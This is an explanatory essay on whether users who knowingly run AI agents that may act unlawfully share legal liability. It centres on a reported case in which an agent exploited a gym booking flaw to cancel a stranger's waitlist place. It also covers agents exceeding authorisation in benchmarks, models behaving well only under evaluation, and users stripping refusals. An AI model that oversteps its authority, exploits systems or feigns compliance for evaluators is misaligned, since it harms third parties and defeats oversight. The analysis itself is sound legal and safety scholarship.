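# Does a user who knowingly employs an AI agent that may break the law share liability for what it does?

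## What is an AI agent that is not guaranteed to follow the law, and who can be held liable for it?

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as sending messages, making purchases or running code. No developer can yet guarantee that an agent will stay within the law, and many users know this. When an agent does something unlawful, a victim seeking compensation or a prosecutor seeking a conviction may pursue those who built the agent, those who supplied it, or the user who gave it the task. How much of the liability falls on the user is an open question in US common law (the body of rules that judges have built up case by case) and in most other legal systems. The relevant rules are mostly much older than AI, and courts made them for cases involving careless people, employers, and the owners of dangerous animals and machines.

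### The gym booking

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had exploited a gym's booking software to get its user into classes. The next day, the BBC's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) named the user as Andrew Bird, from Melbourne. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reprints Bird's account from the BBC. He said he was running OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an AI model tasks by messaging it on WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bird had already let it handle his email, calendar and restaurant bookings.

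Bird first asked the agent to book his gym classes. It booked them months in advance, which the gym's rules forbid, and told him it had manipulated the system to do so. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class. According to Men's Fitness, the booking software checked whether customers had permission to make a reservation but apparently not whether they had permission to cancel one. The agent used this gap to cancel the entry of the person at the front of the queue, and told Bird, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." Bird asked it to undo the cancellation, but it could not, and that person would have had to rejoin at the back. Bird then had the agent write a security report to warn of the flaw.

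Almost all of that is allegation, based on Bird's word and the chat messages that the ABC quoted. The ABC named neither the gym nor the software company, and Engadget got no reply from Anthropic or the software's developer (*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, 2026). Bird declined to speak to the BBC and has deleted his own blog post about the episode without saying why. He also works in the AI business, which made many readers suspicious, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. The model is a little uncertain too, since OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that nobody had specified it. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, issued advice about the incident on 11 August, but the advice attributed the facts to the ABC and added no new findings (ASD, 2026). So it is established that Bird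 told this story and that a government agency took it seriously. What happened inside the booking system is not established, and no court has called it a "hack", as the press did.

The retellings also differ on what the stranger lost. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* says the agent bumped another person from the class itself. ASD and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) say it removed a customer from a waiting list. The waiting list version is almost certainly right, because it matches the message about moving from fourth place to third.

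Engadget's writer could not see what Bird should have done differently, since marketing for AI agents nearly always uses booking as its example and hardly anyone would think to tell an agent not to hack anything. If the account is true, that is a persuasive defence of his first request but a weaker defence of his second. By then Bird had read that the agent had got round one of the gym's rules, and he could move up the queue only at the expense of the people ahead of him. But he says he never meant to cancel anyone's place, and ASD notes that he did not explicitly approve the removal.

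### Developers, deployers and users

*Law-Following AI*, a law-review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues on how the law should treat AI agents, reserves the term "agent" for systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The article acknowledges that a less demanding definition probably suits law and policy better. The broader definition is better because less capable agents can also break the law. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, describes the key step in creating an agent as a developer taking a model that generates text and giving it access to tools and more freedom to act.

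Bird is the user, the person or firm that gives the agent its task and on whose behalf it acts. Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, calls the equivalent party the principal. The developer is whoever builds or trains the system. Bird's agent has two developers, since Anthropic trained the model and Steinberger wrote the program that connects it to websites, email and payment services. A deployer is whoever makes a system available for others to use, such as a bank that puts an agent on its website for customers. Bird's case has no obvious deployer, since he ran the agent for himself, though Anthropic comes close by supplying the model as a service.

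"Deployer" has a second meaning. The EU's AI Act uses the word for those who use an AI system professionally, so a hospital that runs a diagnostic program on its own patients is a deployer under the Act and a user in the sense above. Others use the word more broadly. *Andrew Bird*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Bird as the deployer, though he would not be one under the Act because he was booking his own exercise. This ambiguity affects claims about liability. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, asks whether "developers and deployers" should be liable for the harm agents do, and that question covers private users only if "deployers" includes them.

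### Why the agent is never the defendant

An AI agent cannot be sued because a defendant needs legal personality, the status that allows people and companies to own property, make contracts and owe duties. Solicitors Journal describes legal personality as a precondition of liability in most jurisdictions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from the same premise in its 2026 work on AI harms, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In Canada, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages after the airline's chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal reasoned that a chatbot is not a separate legal entity, according to Clayton Utz's *The Secret Agent*.

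There are also practical reasons not to hold the agent itself liable. An agent has no money to pay damages, and it cannot go to jail (Patrick, 2026, *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*). A court could order someone to switch it off, but the owner would bear the loss and the victim would get nothing. Companies are artificial persons too, but they have assets and human officers who carry out court orders.

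If an AI owes no duties, it is hard to say what "the agent broke the law" means. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares demanding that AIs follow the law to demanding that cows or rocks follow it. One solution, which he calls the fictive approach, is to treat an agent's act as unlawful if a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. Most people already talk this way, and "unlawfully" has that meaning here. O'Keefe would rather have legislatures place real duties on agents, without giving them rights, partly because the comparison with a human will get harder to make as agents do things no human can, such as talking to hundreds of people at once or copying themselves. He may be right about future agents, but the comparison works well enough for Bird's agent, because a human could have sent the gym's software the same cancellation request.

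People and firms would be liable even under the reform that O'Keefe and his co-authors propose. It would enforce an agent's duties through requirements on its design, and through fines and tort claims against those who develop, possess, deploy or use a lawless agent.

### Three ways to lack a guarantee

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "law-following AI" for an agent that refuses unlawful actions even when they would serve its user. Agents can fall short of that standard in different ways, and these differences affect who is to blame.

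Some AI agents have no built-in constraint to follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that serves the user's interests on balance. A henchman avoids offences that would harm its user more than help, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. This makes it hard to recognise, because it will have a clean record if breaking the law has not yet served its user. The designer of such an agent has chosen to leave out the constraint, and a user who knows this and picks the agent anyway has chosen to use one that will break the law when it benefits them.

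The agents that the leading companies sell are meant to be different. O'Keefe and colleagues report that these companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. The instruction sometimes fails. Steinberger said of the gym episode that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", which implies that they sometimes do not. In the same summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had attacked other companies' systems during tests. No company would lightly invent an intrusion into another firm's computers, though some observers suspected that the disclosures doubled as advertising, since a dangerous agent is also a capable one. Nobody decided that an agent of this kind should break the law. The developer tried to prevent it, and the user hoped it would not happen.

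A user may also take an agent that mostly complies with the law and remove whatever made it comply. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone with modest technical skill can retrain it not to refuse. Other users find wording that gets past the refusals, or turn off the requirement that a human approve the agent's actions. In these cases the user has plainly made the dangerous choice. Bird's setup seems to belong with the agents that are trained to comply but fail, though the distinction is not sharp. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that OpenClaw gives a model tools and web access "without strong guardrails". A user who picks such a program accepts weaker protection without removing anything. Steinberger responded that any similar program could have produced the same result.

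Developers have not been able to guarantee that an agent will follow the law because of how they train its underlying model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well on examples and feedback. This gives the model tendencies, whereas a tax calculator follows rules that its developer wrote. The scoring may reward an agent for finishing a task without registering how it did so. This can lead to what ASD calls specification gaming, where an agent technically achieves the objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. The agent will also meet situations unlike any in its training, and its developer cannot test them all or predict its behaviour from the numbers. In tests, current agents commit unlawful acts at rates that vary by model and task but are not zero.

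An AI agent, like a person, can know the law without being disposed to follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues think today's models can reason about law with some reliability, and they base their proposal on that ability. They add that training an agent to be loyal to its user does not give it a disposition to follow the law.

### The law a claim would rest on

Liability can be civil or criminal. In a civil case the victim sues, usually for money, and has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind. One act can lead to both. The gym booking would be hard to prosecute, because The Next Web observes that computer-misuse laws assume a human intruder acting with intent, and Bird denies any such intent.

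A civil claim by the person Bird displaced would fall under tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Most tort liability is fault-based, meaning the defendant must have done something wrong, deliberately or carelessly. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship. The standard example is an employer whose delivery driver runs someone over. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, but courts reserve it for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

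Vicarious and strict liability, the two kinds that require no fault, are hard to apply to the user of an agent. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, and an AI that owes no duties cannot commit one. A court would have to adopt the "as if human" fiction before it could hold the user vicariously liable. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He was speaking of makers, but a court that spared them on those grounds would have little reason to hold users strictly liable.

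That leaves negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, as the likeliest ground for a claim against a user who meant no harm. Lack of intent is no defence to it. Jeannie Paterson, an Australian law professor, said after the gym story that a deployer can be responsible for unintended harm if the harm was foreseeable, according to AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*, and the UK taskforce reached a similar view of businesses and individuals in English law, as Pinsent Masons reports. The victim has to prove four things:

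- Duty: the defendant owed the victim a legal obligation to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell short of what a reasonable person would have done.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it belongs to the risks that made the conduct careless in the first place. Lawyers call that second half proximate cause.
- Harm: the victim suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates.

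AI seems to upset this scheme less than many scholars believe. Herbosch describes their argument that the ordinary idea of causation fails, and existing law with it, because nobody can see into the models or predict them. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event without examining the software. According to Penningtons Law's *AI liability enters the real world*, the English taskforce's statement confirms that English law already has many of the tools it needs. Agents do make it harder to sort out several causes of one event. Andrew Kay, of the security company Illumio, listed three in the gym case, none of which would have been enough alone: the goal Bird set, the agent's autonomy, and the booking system's broken authorisation.

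Harm would probably be the weakest element of a claim against Bird. Courts readily compensate injury and property damage, but they compensate purely financial loss much less often, and a lost place in the queue for a pilates class hardly counts as any of these. If the agent had instead found the same flaw in a hospital's software and cancelled a stranger's place on the surgery list, and the stranger's illness had worsened during the delay, nobody would dispute the harm. The argument would then be about what the user knew about the agent and what a careful person would have done about it.

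## What is the argument that knowing use makes the user liable?

In the hospital version of the gym story, the case against the user would start from what he knew before he set the agent its second task. He wished nobody any harm. But he had already watched the agent get round one set of rules, and he then gave it a job in which getting round the rules would help him. Stated generally, the argument runs:

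1. The user knows that the agent may act unlawfully while doing the task.
2. The user chooses to use it anyway and gains from what it does.
3. The user could have picked a safer agent, added safeguards or done without an agent.
4. The agent acts unlawfully and causes a harm of the kind the user knew about.
5. The user therefore shares responsibility for that harm.

This argument relies on the user's knowledge to show fault, which vicarious liability does not require. But a user who knows the agent may break the law is at fault only if they could reasonably have reduced the risk or avoided it.

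The user's gain matters less in law than it does morally, since a volunteer who drives carelessly is as negligent as a paid courier. But in a passage quoted by their critic Hernandez Delgado (2025) in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law is meant to keep principals from benefiting unjustly by pushing the harms of the relationship onto outsiders.

If Bird's account is true, his second request satisfies most of the argument's premises, since he could have phoned the gym or told the agent to leave other customers' bookings alone. It does not quite satisfy the fourth, because losing a place in a queue is barely a harm.

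Some users are liable without this argument because they ordered the crime. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a gang that tells an agent to find people who have just made money on cryptocurrency and extort them. The agent picks a sixteen-year-old and threatens to send fabricated, humiliating images of him to everyone he knows. It hardly matters what the gang knew about the agent's general tendencies. The harder cases involve people who name the result they want and don't ask how the agent will get it. The article quotes the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and his co-authors, who observe that people who delegate unethical work do this more often than they explicitly order rule-breaking.

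### Why O'Keefe did not want to rely on vicarious liability

Three years before that article, its lead author wrote a series of blog posts under his first name. Cullen (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, considered an agent A that harms someone while trying to benefit its principal P. If A is a person, the law deters A in two ways, by making A liable and by making P vicariously liable. If A is an AI, only P remains, or someone else in the chain such as the developer. He gave four reasons not to count on P's liability to keep A within the law:

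- A sufficiently intelligent agent can avoid detection, or hide whose agent it is. It may often serve P better by evading the law than by obeying it.
- Legal scholars dispute whether vicarious liability covers the acts of AI agents at all. Other routes to a human defendant, such as product liability, have doctrinal problems of their own.
- Vicarious liability alone leaves an AI under fewer constraints than a person doing the same job, because the person would also be directly liable.
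- An agent that can work out when its acts would make P liable can already work out when they would be unlawful. It is simpler to make it obey the law than to make it estimate P's bill.

He found the last reason the most decisive, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose an unlawful shortcut is worth $1,000 to the user, and a victim who traced it would recover $50,000. If the victim has a one in ten chance of tracing it, the expected cost is $5,000 and a loyal agent won't take the shortcut. If the agent can hide the act well enough to cut that chance to one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to $500 and the shortcut becomes profitable. An agent built to refuse unlawful acts would refuse in both cases, since hiding an act does not make it lawful.

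None of this makes the user blameless. Cullen was asking whether P's liability would restrain A, and he allowed that giving principals a reason to constrain their agents "seems important". The scholarly dispute also matters less to a negligence claim, because that claim is about the user's own conduct and the victim need not show that the agent committed a tort. Evasion is still a problem, because a victim who cannot find out whose agent did the damage cannot sue its user under any legal theory.

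The fourth reason supports the case against the user. If developers can build agents that check the law before they act, a user who knowingly picks one that doesn't has passed over a safer option.

### Four sample duties

By 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues were also considering what the law might require of the people around the agent. They list four activities the law could regulate and draft a one-sentence sample duty for each.

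| Activity | Sample duty | What puts a person in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Developing | Take reasonable care to ensure that the agent is law-following | Carelessness |
| Possessing | Do not knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, with exceptions to be specified | Knowledge |
| Deploying | Accept strict liability if the agent is not law-following | Deploying it, however carefully |
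| Using | Do not knowingly use an agent that is not law-following | Knowledge |

"Possessing" an agent would probably mean holding its model weights. The authors don't specify the exceptions, though researchers who study lawless agents would be obvious candidates. The authors suggest that lawmakers could limit the duty on deployers to commercial deployment.

The duty on users is lighter than the one on deployers, because a user violates it only if she knows what kind of agent she has. The draft says only that the knowing user "is liable", which could mean that she owes a victim compensation or the state a fine. The authors allow for both, and they say that civil penalties may sometimes make sense even when an agent's unlawful act injures nobody.

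They offer these duties as options. They also suggest that requirements imposed in advance may suit developers better than civilian users, since developers are few and can more easily absorb the cost. The law would then apply to users mostly after something had gone wrong. They leave for future research whether every principal, or only government bodies, should be barred from using agents that are not law-following. Hernandez Delgado summarises the framework as proposing an obligation to avoid knowing use, which is firmer than the wording of the sample duties. But the authors come close to this elsewhere, writing that developers and principals should have an obligation to ensure that their agents are law-following. So they hold that users should bear some duty but leave its form open.

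### Using a henchman as a breach in itself

A milder proposal relies on ordinary negligence law. A court might hold that using an AI henchman is in itself a breach of the duty of reasonable care, instead of leaving a jury to decide on the facts whether there was a breach. The victim would still have to prove that the henchman caused the injury, but the user could no longer argue that she had supervised it closely or that the task had looked harmless. US courts already treat violations of many safety statutes in a similar way. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits someone has usually breached the duty of care without further argument.

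O'Keefe and colleagues add that this may already be the law to some extent. They cite the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law by the American Law Institute, under which people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. They also draw an analogy with employers who give a worker with known dangerous tendencies a job in which he could foreseeably hurt someone.

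Together, the *Restatement* rule and the employment rule support the claim that a court applying today's law could find a knowing user careless, but neither makes breach automatic. The *Restatement* rule establishes that the user owes a duty, which is a separate element from breach. The employment rule still requires a court to look at the particular job and what the employer could have foreseen.

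Ramakrishnan, one of the co-authors, has since proposed a softer rule for developers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional tort, the victim should be able to go before a jury without further evidence of breach. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful. It would be odd to apply a harsher rule to users, who know much less about the model and cannot retrain most of the agents they use.

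In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues say they do not claim that their proposal should alter "background liability rules" for harms from AI agents. This seems to conflict with a list that includes strict liability for deployers and liability for knowing users, but the two are compatible if the list is read as ways to enforce the proposal. The proposal is that the law should require agents to be law-following, above all in government. Ordinary tort law would continue alongside that requirement, much as drivers need licences and can also be sued for careless driving. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which reports a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, also describes the proposal as a complement to suits against principals.

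But a legislature that enacted the sample duty on users would add to existing law, because a user could violate that duty without injuring anyone. The remark about breach is easier to reconcile with the footnote, because a court that found a henchman's user negligent under existing rules would not be changing those rules.

### Three claims of different strength

The statement that knowing users are liable can therefore mean at least three things:

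- The violation claim: knowingly using an agent that is not law-following is unlawful in itself, even if no harm follows.
- The automatic-breach claim: if such use causes harm, the user has breached the duty of care, whatever precautions she took.
- The evidence claim: what the user knew is one of the facts a court weighs when it decides whether she took reasonable care.

Imagine a haulage firm that uses an agent to assign shifts to self-employed drivers. The firm knows that the agent has sometimes assigned longer hours than the law allows, so a manager checks every rota. One week she misses an illegal shift, and an exhausted driver hits a cyclist.

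On the violation claim, the firm was already breaking the law before the crash, and a regulator could have fined it even if there had been no crash. On the automatic-breach claim, the firm is liable to the cyclist, and the manager's checks are no defence. On the evidence claim, a court would hear what the firm knew, how thorough the checks were and what a more reliable scheduling program would have cost, and the firm might win.

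The claims also differ in how much new law they require. The violation claim requires a statute. Judges could adopt the automatic-breach claim without one, but they would have to decide in advance a question they normally decide on the facts of each case. The evidence claim describes how negligence law already works.

### Replacing a person with an AI

Ayres and Balkin (2024) give another argument for user liability in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on intent, and current AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do. Ayres and Balkin worry that this could give immunity to people who use AI. They therefore propose judging the people and organisations behind an agent by objective standards such as reasonable care. Their general principle is that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human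 agent".

The haulage firm would have had to supervise a human scheduler with the same record, and by this principle it has the same duty when it uses software instead. Under the same principle, users cannot avoid liability by pleading ignorance of what the agent was doing. Ayres and Balkin give the example of an AI that makes a contract for its principal, who may not then object that she did not know what it was doing.

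The principle sets a minimum and does not make using AI suspect in itself. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin make the user's duty depend on how reliable the program is. Language models sometimes invent facts, so a user who asks one about a person's crimes should take reasonable steps to check the answer before publishing it. Ayres and Balkin thought in 2024 that users could not reasonably rely on such answers unchecked, but expected that some later models might be good enough to trust. Under that approach, a user's knowledge of an agent's faults is evidence of carelessness, and its weight changes as agents improve.

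Keeping the user's duty the same may still leave victims worse off. Someone injured by a human scheduler's negligence can sue both the scheduler and the firm, but an AI scheduler cannot be sued. That is a reason to require more of the user than the principle does. On the other side, Lawfare reports a concern that an AI may behave much more culpably than its principal, for instance by using criminal means to carry out an innocent command, and that holding the principal fully responsible would then be unjust. Philosophers call this the "responsibility gap". Both points seem right, and the user's knowledge helps to reconcile them. The command "Get me into the class" is much less innocent from someone who has seen the agent tamper with the booking system than from someone who expects it to fill in a form.

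### No agent is guaranteed to obey the law

The main objection is to the first premise. Every informed user of an agent knows that it *may* act unlawfully, just as anyone who hires a person knows that the person may. If that knowledge is enough for liability, nobody can delegate anything without risking liability.

Supporters of law-following AI accept the facts behind this objection. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even law-following agents will occasionally need to break the law, and they treat liability for those cases as a separate question. In discussing tests before release, they look for an agent that is "sufficiently law following" and reaches some minimum score. Lawfare reports that less than perfect obedience is probably right for many laws. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits, and automatic compliance could apply some rules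 more strictly than legislators ever intended.

A good test score does not guarantee that an agent will obey the law either. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. She calls the resulting risk "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law during evaluation and breaks it once oversight weakens.

The objection defeats the violation claim if "not law-following" means "not guaranteed to follow the law", because every informed user would then be breaking the law. The rule would also penalize people for learning about an agent, since a firm that read the developer's safety report before switching the agent on would violate the rule, while a firm that never opened the report might not.

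One reply is that "law-following" describes an agent's disposition and does not require a perfect record. O'Keefe and colleagues aim their sample duties at henchmen, which have no disposition to obey the law, so the duties are not meant for users of an ordinary commercial agent that occasionally breaks it.

The comparison with human workers is also weaker than it looks, because employees can be sued or jailed, and most have some respect for the law. Neither restraint applies to an AI henchman, so its user has given up protections that employers normally have.

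This reply works for users who know they have a henchman. But the law would need an agreed test for when an agent is "sufficiently" law-following, and most users could not apply it themselves, particularly because a cautious henchman may have a clean record. The reply also doesn't cover the agents most people use, which developers have trained, with imperfect success, to obey the law.

A better reply is to change the premise so that liability requires more than knowing that the agent might break the law. The user should have to know of a risk that is serious or specific to the task, and that she could reasonably have reduced. Agents that are not guaranteed to obey the law can differ widely in how often they break it. Suppose one breaks the law once in 50 tasks and another once in 5,000. Over a thousand tasks, the first would commit about twenty unlawful acts and the second most likely none.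 A court can criticise a user who knows those figures and picks the first agent to save a few dollars, even though neither agent came with a guarantee. Similarly, an employer is not negligent for hiring someone who might steal, but may be negligent for giving the keys to a known thief.

This reply needs a baseline, and scholars disagree about which to use. One option is a reasonable person doing the same job, but some participants at the Cambridge workshop thought that too lenient, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Lawfare describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis that would count an AI's conduct as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all actors, human and AI, who do the same thing. That standard would become stricter as agents improved. Diamantis proposed it for judging the AI, but a user who knew that her agent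 did worse than the combined rate would have trouble justifying her decision to keep using it.

With the premise changed, the evidence claim still holds, because it never depended on the lack of a guarantee being enough by itself. The automatic-breach claim holds only for people who knowingly use a henchman when a law-following agent would have done the job. Most of them would lose under ordinary negligence rules anyway, so the claim's main effect would be to spare victims from arguing about precautions. The violation claim has no basis in general tort law. To enact it, a legislature would first have to define an acceptable agent and give users a way to recognise one. Until then, the haulage firm's knowledge counts against it, its manager's checks count in its favour, and the cyclist has to persuade a court that the checks were not good enough.

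## What must the user have known, and how could it be proved?

The cyclist's lawyer would start with what the haulage firm knew about its scheduling agent before the crash. A court would treat a manager who had a vague sense that computers go wrong very differently from one who had a folder of illegal rotas the agent had produced, though both could be said to have known that the agent might break the law.

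### Four grades of knowledge

| What the user knows | At the haulage firm | What it supports in US tort law |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes mistakes | The manager has heard that chatbots invent facts | A duty to make ordinary checks where a mistake could do serious harm |
| Agents of this kind sometimes act unlawfully | She has read that scheduling agents exceed legal limits on hours | Foreseeable harm, and a reason to find out more or take precautions |
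| This agent has acted unlawfully before | She has corrected three of its illegal rotas | Strong evidence of negligence if she did nothing to prevent a repeat, and of recklessness if she saw a serious danger and ignored it |
| This agent will almost certainly act unlawfully now | She gives it more deliveries than the drivers can lawfully make and tells it to cover them all | Intent as to the illegal rota, and probably recklessness as to a crash |

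Almost everyone who uses AI knows that it makes mistakes, so that knowledge does little to separate careless users from careful ones. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a new rule that would make users strictly criminally liable where the risk is common knowledge.

Knowing that this agent has broken the law before is much more damaging, because the user then knows what to guard against. If Bird's account is true, he was in roughly this position when he made his second request, though he had not yet seen the agent harm another customer.

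US tort law treats people as intending a result, not merely as negligent, if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow, even if they would prefer that it didn't. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* advises courts to apply this test only where the likely victim is a particular person or one of a small group. Under that limit, a firm that orders thousands of rotas from an imperfect agent does not intend a resulting crash, even though it can be practically certain that some of the rotas will be illegal. Similarly, a builder does not intend the injuries that are statistically expected on a large construction site.

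### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and deliberate ignorance

Actual knowledge is what the user was aware of. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats her as knowing because a reasonable person in her position would have known it. A negligence claim can rest on either. If the haulage firm's software emails the manager a list of overlong shifts every Friday, she cannot defend herself by proving that she never opened the emails. She need not investigate every conceivable fault, but she must respond to signs that would make a reasonable manager look further.

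The leading US definition of deliberate ignorance comes from a civil case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Supreme Court borrowed this test from criminal law and applied it to a manufacturer that had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the manufacturer as knowing of the patent. A manager who turns off the Friday emails because she expects bad news would meet the test, but one who just leaves them unread probably would not.

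The distinction seldom matters in ordinary negligence, where both managers are likely to lose, but it matters under a rule that requires knowledge, such as the sample duty on users from O'Keefe and colleagues. Unless the legislature defined "knowingly" more broadly, the manager with the unread emails could say she did not know.

Copyright law raises the same difficulty. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a claim against the user for contributory infringement would falter because such a general instruction is not evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. That seems right for a user's first report. It is much less convincing if the user has already received a publisher's complaint about an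 earlier report, since a court would then read the same prompt in light of that complaint.

### What could a user have known by late 2026?

Anyone who followed the news in 2026 could have known that agents sometimes act unlawfully. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by agents, notes that agents have carried out several operations against computer systems that "would be charged as felonies had a person done them". It is harder to find out how often an agent breaks the law during ordinary work.

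Two tests come close to measuring this. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave models harmless requests inside simulated European organisations. Each request could be carried out lawfully or unlawfully, and a program checked the agent's first action against EU rules on matters such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) made models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A fictional state regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and its strictest wording required buying from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one.

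Other researchers have measured related failures. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sets 97 workplace tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring a second signature on a payment. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds 286 everyday tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and the agent posts her confidential code on a public forum.

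| Test | What counted as a failure | Models | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues | An action that broke EU law | Seven, from 2025 or earlier | 44.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 61.9% (Qwen3 14B) |
| Okamoto and colleagues | Choosing an uncertified supplier | Twelve, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.5% to 56.5%, depending on the model |
| Lee and colleagues | Breaking a rule found in a company document | Twelve with published weights | 32.2% on average, or 43.6% when told to persist |
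| Lee and colleagues | Breaking the same rule when the user had stated it | The same twelve | 4.7% on average, or 8.5% when told to persist |
| Zhang and colleagues | Doing something the user had not authorised | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 | 19.2% on average, from 10.5% to 26.6% by set-up |

None of these figures measures how often agents break the law in normal use. The researchers chose situations in which agents were likely to go wrong, and many of the rules they tested were company policies or limits set by the user. Even a test based on law leaves some legal questions open. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) counts a violation when an agent picks material whose use would infringe "absent a license or applicable defense", but a court would have to consider whether a licence or defence applied.

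So a user could fairly object that a benchmark did not show how often her own agent would break the law. The victim could answer that notice of a real risk is enough, and that the user had it if the test resembled her task. The haulage firm's agent has to fill every shift while obeying a limit on hours, which is close to the conflict that Lee and colleagues set up. A manager who had read their results could hardly claim to be surprised by an illegal rota.

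The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests roughly equivalent to Bird's situation, in which a model called Beam could finish its task by a shortcut that harmed third parties. It took the shortcut in one of five runs where the software had an authorisation bug, and in three of five where an administrator's login was weak. Five runs per condition are far too few to establish a rate, but the results make it harder to dismiss the gym story as a freak event. For the hospital version, *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act for patients. The agents read the instructions on consent in 76% of runs, but even then they often broke the rules, for instance by scheduling care without the patient's permission.

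Comparisons within a single test are more informative than the overall rates. In Lee and colleagues' test, GLM 5.3 broke documented rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%, on the same tasks and with the same instruction to persist. A firm that knew this would know that its choice of model could greatly affect how often its agent broke rules. But it could not assume that GLM 5.3 was safe in general, because it had the worst result in Zhang and colleagues' test.

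The developers' own figures are much lower. In the September 2026 system card for its Mythos 5.1 model, a published account of the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that certain unauthorised steps occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the individual responses it monitored. But an agent may need many responses to finish one task. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an agent told to persist typically called its model 40 times. At one unauthorised step per 10,000 calls, up to one task in 250 would contain such a step. A firm that gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day could expect such steps in up to four of them, though many of these steps would break no law.

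OpenAI's public claims are mostly comparative. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope and much less likely to make unauthorised transactions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. A user who read this would know that the newer model was safer than the older one, but not how often either would do something unlawful.

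### Promises, warnings and advertising

Developers also publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which Krook describes as setting out the intended behaviour of ChatGPT's model, and Anthropic has a similar document that it calls a constitution. A user can reasonably be somewhat reassured by these documents and by the companies' instructions to their agents to follow the law, but neither guarantees that an agent will always behave as its developer intends.

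The same companies publish evidence that it does not. In June 2026 Anthropic warned in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes still engages in "reckless or destructive actions", but in the launch announcement it called the model's level of misaligned behaviour "low". Both statements can be true, but a customer who read only the announcement would get a more favourable impression. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar contrast in its list of revisions. In one entry, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In another, added three weeks later, it introduces its personal agents, called dots, as "always-on agents built to handle everything".

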